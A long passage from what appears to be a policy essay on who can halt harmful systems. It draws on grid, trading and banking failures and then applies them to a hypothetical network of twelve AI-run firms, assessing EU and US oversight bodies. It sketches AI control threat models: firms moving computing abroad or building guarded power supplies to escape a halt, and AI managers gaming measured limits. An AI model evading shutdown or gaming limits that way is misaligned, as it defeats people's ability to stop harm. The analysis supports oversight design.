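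FirstEnergy's operators were the people closest to the decision. A regional coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator, was supposed to monitor the wider area, but it had poor information too. *Report Fails to Identify Real Cause of 2003 Blackout* (Hauter, 2004) cites the task force's finding that companies could operate without a full picture of the grid's reliability and that no single independent body had one. Hauter, who worked for the consumer group Public Citizen, thought deregulation was the real cause of the blackout.

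NERC, the industry's own reliability body, reached similar conclusions about the operators. Its *August 14, 2003, Blackout* lists factors that this blackout shared with earlier ones, including poor training in recognising and responding to emergencies and operators' inability to see what was happening on the system. It also found that several organisations had violated NERC's operating policies, which were voluntary at the time.

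The task force recommended that lawmakers and regulators shield operators from lawsuits when they cut load under approved guidelines, and say publicly that doing so is not a sign of failure. The protection matters because an operator who blacks out half of Cleveland to prevent a larger blackout cannot show afterwards that the larger one would have happened.

In the rough model of officials who care only about blame, such a shield could lead even the twelve who would otherwise never order a halt to do so. If approved guidelines cut the blame for a needless halt to a fifth of what it was, each of the twelve would halt once the danger was more than about 39% likely. But an official with sole responsibility would then halt at only 4%, far below the 15% at which halting is worthwhile for society. The task force avoided giving operators that much freedom by limiting protection to those who followed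 the guidelines.

The task force also wanted mandatory reliability standards with penalties, according to Knowledge Problem's *Final Blackout Report Released Today*, and independent funding for NERC so that the companies it oversaw could not control it. Congress gave the standards legal force in 2005, and they became enforceable in 2007. Later standards gave transmission operators "clear decision-making authority" to do whatever was needed to keep their area reliable, and required them to use it in an emergency. They also let regional reliability coordinators give orders to separate companies, which must comply unless an order is unsafe, unlawful or physically impossible. A coordinator can act faster than the Financial Stability Oversight Council, whose members have to vote.

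Operators in Texas used this kind of authority in February 2021, when a winter storm shut down many power stations. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, ordered utilities to cut as much as 20,000 megawatts of demand. The grid's frequency, which falls when demand exceeds supply, had dropped so low that many more generators could have disconnected within about five minutes. The cuts kept the grid from collapsing, but millions of people lost power in freezing weather, and more than 200 died in the storm and its aftermath. Some of the cuts also removed power from gas facilities that supplied power stations.

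ERCOT's board dismissed its chief executive a few weeks later. People were angry about the whole crisis, including the lack of preparation for cold, so his dismissal was not simply a punishment for cutting load. In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court held that sovereign immunity protected ERCOT from lawsuits over the storm. Someone who orders a justified halt may keep their legal protection and still lose their job.

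### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Unlike the managers around Piper Alpha, Knight Capital could have stopped the whole problem by itself. The firm handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its automated system for sending orders to the market malfunctioned, and Knight lost more than $460m in about 45 minutes.

The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician copied Knight's new software for a New York Stock Exchange programme to only seven of the eight servers that needed it. The eighth still had old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight had since moved the part of the code that counted completed trades, so Power Peg kept trading after orders had been filled. It turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares.

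Knight had warnings before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails mentioning an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Senior staff then saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2m limit. Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The main monitoring screen gave no automatic warnings and did not show the limits, so anyone watching had to know them already. The account also held positions from several sources, and staff could not quickly tell where the new positions were coming from.

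Knight had no procedure for halting the order router and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. It relied mainly on its technology staff, who looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers then began running Power Peg too, which made things worse.

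This looks like an ordinary mistake by people under pressure. It also shows why a procedure should specify when to stop, so that staff don't have to find out what is wrong first. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, so it knew how to build them.

The SEC had adopted a rule in 2010 that made brokers responsible for controlling their own access to the market. Brokers must have automatic controls that prevent mistaken orders and orders above preset financial limits, and must review those controls every year. The chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate in March 2012, but it certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply, a drafting error that nobody noticed. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements in a report to him.

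Knight agreed to pay $12m, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The penalty was under 3% of what the firm had already lost. Law firms told other brokers to learn from the case, and one lesson in WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* was to have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. Since 2018, European rules have required firms that use trading algorithms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately in an emergency.

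The Knight case weakens the argument for relying on liability. Knight bore most of the cost itself and wanted to stop, but still took 45 minutes to do so. It had already lost nearly $7.5m in October 2011, when a trading desk used test data in the live market. Knight fixed that fault but didn't check whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

### Naming who answers for each part of a bank

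After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators found it hard to hold senior bankers personally responsible. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards reported in 2013 that leading bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. This was almost exactly what Thompson meant by the problem of many hands.

The response was the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016. Banks must give each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities and keep a map showing how these responsibilities fit together across the firm. Regulators must approve senior managers before they start work. When a bank breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the manager responsible for that area if she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The government extended the regime to insurers in 2018 and to most other financial firms in 2019.

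Parliament first intended to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps. Ministers dropped this requirement before it took effect, so the regulator has to prove that managers didn't take those steps. A separate offence, carrying up to seven years in prison, covers senior managers whose reckless decisions cause a bank to fail.

In 2020 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, published an evaluation in which about 95% of the firms it surveyed thought the regime was improving individual behaviour. That is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the firms were answering their own supervisor and had already spent money on complying. A survey also cannot show how many bad decisions managers stopped.

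Regulators have rarely fined individual senior managers. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. They later fined and banned him for misleading them about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. In 2025 a tribunal upheld the ban but reduced the fine to about £1.1m. Both cases concerned his own conduct more than a failure to stop something.

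Carlos Abarca's case is closer to a failure to stop. He was the chief information officer of TSB, a bank that moved its customer records to a new computer system in April 2018. Many of its 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts, and services did not return to normal until December. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Abarca £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure the bank properly supervised the system's supplier. He had accepted the supplier's assurances that it was ready without checking them enough. TSB itself paid £48.65m in fines.

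Abarca could have advised the board to delay the move, but his statement of responsibilities set no conditions under which he had to. The regime makes it easier to find out afterwards who should have asked more questions. Whether managers ask them beforehand depends on how much they fear being investigated by a regulator, and two well-known cases in seven years may not worry many of them.

In July 2025 the government and regulators proposed making the regime less burdensome, and the Treasury aimed to halve its cost to firms. The Treasury proposed replacing the certification rules for less senior staff with lighter ones and letting firms fill some senior posts without prior approval. Regulators proposed quicker changes to their own rules, such as giving a firm 12 weeks to apply for approval when a senior manager leaves unexpectedly. They planned to publish final rules for this first stage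 in 2026, while the larger changes needed legislation. The proposals keep the central idea of naming a senior person for each responsibility.

### Why some of them stopped and others did not

| Case | Who could have stopped it | What they had on paper | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piper Alpha | The managers of Tartan and Claymore | Authority over their own platforms | Shut down the oil after roughly 40 and 60 minutes |
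| Deepwater Horizon | Anyone on the rig | A right to stop unsafe work | Carried on until the blowout |
| 2003 blackout | FirstEnergy's operators | Voluntary industry policies | Cut no load before the failure spread |
| Knight Capital | Its technology staff | No procedure for switching off the router | Stopped it after about 45 minutes |
| TSB | The chief information officer and the board | Written responsibilities | Went ahead with the move |

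People with formal authority to stop work did not reliably use it. These cases are a biased sample, because nobody holds a public inquiry into a rig that stopped work and turned out to be fine. They can show what was missing when named people failed to stop something, but not how often such failures happen.

Somebody in the organisation usually had the crucial information, but the person who could act on it did not receive it in a form they understood. FirstEnergy's computer staff knew the servers had failed, and Knight's warnings sat in unread emails. The Deepwater Horizon crew had the pressure reading but explained it away. More authority would have done little good without better information or training.

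Unlike FirstEnergy's operators, the Texas operators could see one number falling and had rules for what to do when it fell. FirstEnergy's operators would have had to infer the danger from scattered reports and then choose to black out a city. The two emergencies differ in too many ways to prove that the rules explain the different outcomes, since the Texas operators also had working alarms and enforceable standards. But Piper Alpha and Knight Capital suggest that rules help. In both, people delayed stopping while they tried to find out more, and a rule could have required them to stop first.

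Fear of the consequences of stopping is harder to measure. The survey on the Deepwater Horizon suggests that workers there felt it, and the task force thought it serious enough to recommend legal protection for operators who cut load. Nobody has shown how many operators would have acted sooner if they had been less afraid. Knight's staff had little reason to fear criticism for switching off a system that was losing $10m a minute, so fear can't be the whole explanation.

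The cases also differ in how far each person's authority reached. Knight needed to stop only its own system. The managers of Tartan and Claymore could each stop only part of the oil, and Cullen recommended that connected platforms agree in advance when to shut down. The electricity industry went further and let a coordinator give orders to separate companies. Both remedies depend on knowing who is connected to whom, which is fairly easy when the connections are pipes and power lines. It is harder for the twelve firms, which are also connected through a river that does not appear in any of their contracts with one another.

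## What a stop authority over AI-run firms would need

The Texas operators who cut power in 2021 could give orders to many separate companies. They had one number to watch, equipment that worked and a written duty to act. Nobody has any of these for the twelve firms. A stop authority that could end the $120bn of harm would need five things:

- **A mandate:** legal power over enough of the network to end the harm, including firms that join it later.
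- **Sight:** information about what the firms are doing together.
- **Means:** a practical way to make the firms stop, even if they refuse.
- **Protection:** security for an official who orders a halt in good faith and turns out to be wrong.
- **Answerability:** consequences for an official who should have ordered a halt and didn't.

### A mandate wider than any one firm

Authority over exactly nine firms is barely enough, because every one of them has to obey. If each is 95% likely to comply with an order, all nine will comply only 63% of the time. If the authority orders all twelve to halt, at least nine will do so 99.8% of the time. Once it is sure that nine will stay halted, it can let the other three restart, which saves their $6bn of gains.

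The order also has to apply to any firm that takes over the business. If a new carrier takes over the freight firm's contracts, the order should bind that carrier from its first day.

Legislators would have to define the harms that justify a stop. A law written only for prices or rivers would miss other damage the network might do. A general power to prevent serious harm from automated companies would cover all of these, but it would invite lawsuits over what counts as serious. One compromise is to set limits on things people can already measure, such as the firms' combined water use, and add a narrower emergency power for everything else.

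If four of the firms are in a country that will not cooperate, rewording the mandate will not help, and it would have to come from a treaty.

### Watching the "algorithmic economy"

Critch and Russell make the most developed proposal for letting somebody see the network. They compare the problem to lead in food. The amount in one meal is too small for a consumer to notice, but lead builds up and damages people's minds, so a public body sets standards and makes shops keep records. The small amounts of water that the twelve firms take from the river add up in the same way.

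They therefore want one or more institutions to oversee the "algorithmic economy", the worldwide activity of algorithms that run without people. Companies would submit auditable reports on their use of computing and communications, much as they already account for money or controlled substances. The institutions would combine these reports to look for dangerous patterns that no single company is responsible for preventing, or could even notice. They would also assess whether people could still shut down or redirect the algorithmic economy, and watch for production webs that were becoming self-contained.

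That assessment is the most useful part of the proposal, because it can warn people before any harm is visible. In the twelve-firm example, a halt still works if up to three firms are out of reach. If one firm moved its computers abroad and another built its own power supply behind a guarded fence, the institution would report that a halt could still work after losing one more firm, but not two. Once a fourth firm is out of reach, nobody can end any harm the firms cause, even if they are still behaving well at that point. A stop authority would therefore have good reason to act when the third firm gets out of reach.

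Critch and Russell leave open whether the public, governments, an international organisation or a professional standards body should see the combined reports. They expect the work to need a new discipline that joins control theory, operations research, economics, law and political theory. They also mention that computing use could trigger oversight, and cite a 2023 proposal that companies report clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips. Such a threshold would catch the developer of a large model but probably miss a freight firm that rents a little computing.

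Reports on computing would contain no information about the river, so the institution would also need physical readings, taken by people or instruments that the firms do not control. Critch and Russell's institution would watch and assess. They call for regulation too, but they don't give anyone the job of ordering a halt.

### Means that work on the day

A written order is enough to stop a firm that obeys the law, but to stop one that doesn't, the authority needs to control something the firm depends on, such as electricity, payments, computing or the AI system itself. The vendor of the management system could in principle switch it off in all twelve firms at once. But a firm that could install a rival's system within a few days would be stopped only for those days.

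California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down every copy under their control, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would not have covered copies that customers ran themselves.

The firms also have to stop safely. If the power firm shuts down first, the other eleven may stop within hours, but so may the hospitals, and the freight firm's lorries may be carrying insulin. The authority would need to plan the order of closure, and it could test the plan by stopping one firm at a time for a day. It would also learn which firms could carry on without the network's power or credit.

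A control that halts nine firms at once is dangerous, since a hostile state or a criminal might use it. Several people could hold the keys, provided they are obliged to turn them when the official gives a valid order. Otherwise any keyholder could prevent a halt.

### Protection and answerability

An official who cannot be blamed for a needless halt may order too many halts. The grid investigators' compromise, which protects only operators who follow approved guidelines, would also suit a stop authority. ERCOT's chief executive lost his job despite his employer's immunity, so the official would also need a fixed term and a rule against dismissing her merely because a lawful halt was unpopular.

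To be answerable, a stop authority needs to record its decisions not to act. Most of its decisions will be of this kind, and without a record nobody can later say which one was wrong. The official could be required to publish a decision, with her reasons for letting the firms run, on a fixed date each quarter and within days whenever the combined readings pass a limit. People who live by the river could have the right to ask for a decision and to challenge a refusal in court.

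It matters whom she answers to. If the government taxes the twelve firms' $24bn of gains at 25%, it collects $6bn that it would lose in a full halt, so a finance minister would not be a neutral judge of whether she had waited too long. A parliamentary committee would be better placed, though its members may represent voters who work for the firms.

### What the European Union could stop

Of the public bodies that oversee AI developers in Europe, the European Commission has the broadest power. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission "may request" that a model's provider meet its legal obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before asking a provider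 to reduce a risk, the Commission must have evaluated the model and found serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk across the EU. A provider that refuses a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

The Commission may use this power but has no duty to. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first, and if the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces a recital that gives providers further procedural rights. Under the regulation cited in that recital, a company normally has at least ten working days to respond before a decision, unless the matter is urgent. That is a reasonable period for a dispute over paperwork, but it is a long time to wait during an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

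The Commission's power covers models, not the freight or electricity businesses that use them. If all twelve firms ran on one general-purpose model, a recall might stop them all within the EU, though they could look for another model. If they ran on several models, the Commission would need a case against each model, and every provider could say that its model had done nothing unusual.

The Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) goes further on who should do what inside a company. Developers of the most advanced models can sign it, and those that do agree to divide responsibility for systemic risk among four functions: overseeing how the company manages the risk, owning the risk, supporting and monitoring the people who own it, and checking independently that the arrangements work. They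 also agree to give the people in these roles enough resources.

More importantly for a halt, they commit to continue developing or selling a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This is close to a written duty to stop, but each developer sets its own standard of acceptability for its own model. The chapter singles out the risks of weapons such as biological ones, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, so a dry river would be hard to fit in. Meta declined to sign the code.

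Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a stop button. It requires that a person overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" so that it halts in a safe state. According to a recital on the Mishcon de Reya site, overseers should also have the competence, training and authority to do the job. A separate article requires companies that use such a system to suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk to people's health, safety or rights.

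That is a duty to halt, but it applies to one system at a time, and only in fields the Act lists as high-risk. The power firm's control software might qualify, but the freight firm's contracting system probably would not. The rules had not yet begun to apply in December 2026. *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for most listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

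### What the United States could stop

American state laws on advanced AI rely mainly on disclosure. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state's emergency office, and lets the attorney general seek penalties of up to $1m per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and applies from January 2027. These laws make individual developers more transparent, but they don't let an official order a network to halt.

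The federal White House Accord of 29 September 2026 asks companies to check themselves. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to test those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee everything and make sure problems are fixed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it sets up no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

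A board committee could treat a halt as one way of fixing a problem, but the four layers include no rule for when to do so. The scope is even narrower, because the signatories agreed that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is already the twelve boards' position. But they promised to meet regularly to agree on safety standards, and those meetings might be the closest thing to a forum for discussing a joint halt.

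By December the companies had agreed to some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports a White House statement that the companies would hire external auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027, and they would "aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date.

The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October, cannot order anyone to stop, though it sounds like a stop authority. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will coordinate federal efforts to keep the country ahead in AI while protecting Americans' interests. It had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report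 was due around the start of February 2027. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, its charter also tells it to review how companies report breaches and to recommend stronger responses under existing powers. It could therefore recommend a stop authority's first two requirements.

Its chair does not seem to want that power. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Clayton rejected a pause on more advanced models and thought existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with harms. He compared the task to aviation, where he said the country had promoted the industry and safety at the same time. That comparison partly counts against him, because Congress removed promoting air travel from the US aviation regulator's duties in 1996, after a ValuJet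 airliner crashed in Florida and critics argued that the role conflicted with safety.

The Justice Department formed its own task force in the autumn. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that the task force coordinates criminal and civil cases over the misuse of AI. The task force could ask a court to stop a firm that broke the law, but none of the twelve firms in the example has broken it.

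| Body in December 2026 | What it could stop | Must it act? | To whom it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | A general-purpose model in the EU, by a request backed with fines | No | The European Parliament and the EU's courts |
| Developers that signed the EU code | Their own models | Yes, by their own promise, if they judge the risk unacceptable | Their boards, and the Commission's AI Office |
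| Human overseers under Article 14 | One high-risk system | Not yet; companies must later suspend a system they think is a risk | Their employer, which answers to national regulators |
| California's attorney general | Nothing directly; can seek penalties | No | Voters and the courts |
| Board committees under the White House Accord | Whatever their own company lets them | No, though they have promised to see problems fixed | Their company's shareholders |
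| Super Intelligence Force | Nothing | It must report within 120 days | The president and his chief of staff |
| US Justice Department | Unlawful conduct, through a court | No | The president, with Congress able to question it |

Nobody in the table could order nine of the twelve firms to halt. The bodies that can see the most have the weakest powers, and the people with the strongest duties control only a single model or system.

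### Mistakes and misuse

The drawback of giving one body this power is that it might be wrong. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the danger is real, and that a single authority misses a real danger 20% of the time and orders a needless halt 5% of the time when there is no danger. Missing a real danger costs the public the $102bn that halting nine firms would have saved, and a needless halt costs $18bn. The next table compares several arrangements, assuming that the bodies make mistakes independently and ignoring disruption.

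| Who can order a halt | Misses a real danger | Halts needlessly | Average cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body | 20% | 5% | $6.8bn |
| Either of two bodies | 4% | 9.8% | $2.5bn |
| Any of three bodies | 0.8% | 14.3% | $2.0bn |
| Two bodies that must agree | 36% | 0.3% | $11.0bn |

Several bodies that can each halt the firms alone do much better than one, and requiring two to agree does worse. A fourth body would raise the cost again, because its needless halts would cost more than it saved by catching dangers. If people depend heavily on the firms, a needless halt costs more than $18bn and the best number of bodies is lower.

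Sharing the job of ordering a halt between two bodies may make each less careful. If each missed 45% of real dangers because it was counting on the other, together they would miss as many as one body does alone. A law can reduce this temptation by putting the bodies in order. The first might have ten days to decide after the readings pass a limit. If it hasn't ordered a halt by then, the duty passes to the second, and everybody can tell whose turn it is. But the elected dictatorship theorem implies that nobody would then be responsible, on the strict test, for a mistaken halt.

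Tibebu and Shemtaga also prefer several centres of power, for a different reason. They cite the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who found that overlapping local institutions could manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems. Her finding is encouraging for the river, where farmers and the firms' neighbours could notice a problem before a distant official did. But Ostrom's successful groups usually knew who was using the resource and could punish members who took too much. The families by the river cannot do either until somebody gives them the meter readings and the power to act on them.

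Misuse is harder to guard against. An official who can halt any nine of the twelve firms also chooses which three stay open. Staying open is worth $2bn to each of the three, so a firm could offer the official a large bribe. Legislators could remove most of the temptation by choosing the three by lottery and sharing their $6bn among all twelve firms, at $0.5bn each.

A government could also use the threat of a halt to punish a firm that criticised it. An official who reports directly to a president, as Clayton does, would find it hard to refuse. A fixed term, published reasons, quick court review and orders that expire unless renewed all reduce this risk, but they don't remove it. A country with weak courts might be right to prefer an authority that can act only on measured harms.

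The official may also become a scapegoat, or in Elish's term a moral crumple zone. She could protect herself by publicly telling the legislature each year which of the five requirements are unmet. If she reports that she cannot see two firms' meters and the legislators do nothing, investigators will know that the legislature was partly responsible for the failure.

### When people cannot live without the network

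Critch and Russell compare dependence on AI to that of ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else and end up protecting the trees. If people came to depend on the twelve firms in this way, an authority might have every power it needed to stop them and still be right not to.

The cost of a halt depends on when it happens. Suppose halting nine firms today would cause $20bn of disruption, and that this grows by 30% a year as people give up other suppliers. After six years the disruption would be about $97bn, just under the $102bn of harm that a halt would prevent. After seven it would be about $125bn, and the halt would do more damage than it prevented.

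The best reply is to make the authority responsible for keeping a halt practical, starting long before it needs one. It could require stocks of food and medicine, or pay some human-run suppliers to stay open. This costs money every year for an emergency that may never come, and voters tend to resent that kind of spending. It still seems better than finding out in year seven that a halt is no longer possible.

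Partial halts can help too. The firms take a fifth more water than the river can safely lose, so the authority could tell each of them to cut its use by a sixth, and none would have to close. But this works only when less activity means less harm. If the harm ends only when the ninth firm closes, closing firms one at a time is dangerous, because a nervous government might stop at the eighth. The authority would have to announce the whole sequence at the start and commit to finishing it.

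### An authority that waits too long

Naming an official removes the excuse that somebody else might act, but she may still want to wait for one more reading. To counter this, the firms' permission to operate as a network could expire every year unless an official renewed it. In the earlier model, officials care only about blame. If any of twelve could renew, the one who signed would take all the blame for a disaster, while all twelve would share the blame for a needless halt. Nobody would sign unless the danger was below about 2%, far under the 15% at which society should halt. If one official has sole responsibility, expiry makes no difference in the model, and she still halts at about 18%. Expiry might help somewhat in practice, since real officials seem to find it easier to leave things alone than to change them, but one official would still need to be named.

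Automatic triggers avoid the official's hesitation. American stock exchanges stop all trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7% in a day, and this happened four times in March 2020 without anyone having to decide. In the flash crash of 2010, an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in a key futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. Critch and Russell credit people with reversing the damage, and people did cancel many of the trades, but only after the automatic pause.

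An automatic trigger depends on a measured limit, and firms will try to stay just within it. If the limit covers water from the river, twelve AI managers told to maximise contracts may start pumping from wells instead. A trigger can also cause what it is meant to prevent. When China introduced automatic halts to share trading in January 2016, investors apparently rushed to sell before trading stopped. The halts closed the market early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the rule. A law with an automatic trigger would therefore have to specify who may suspend it, for how long, and who must explain the decision afterwards.
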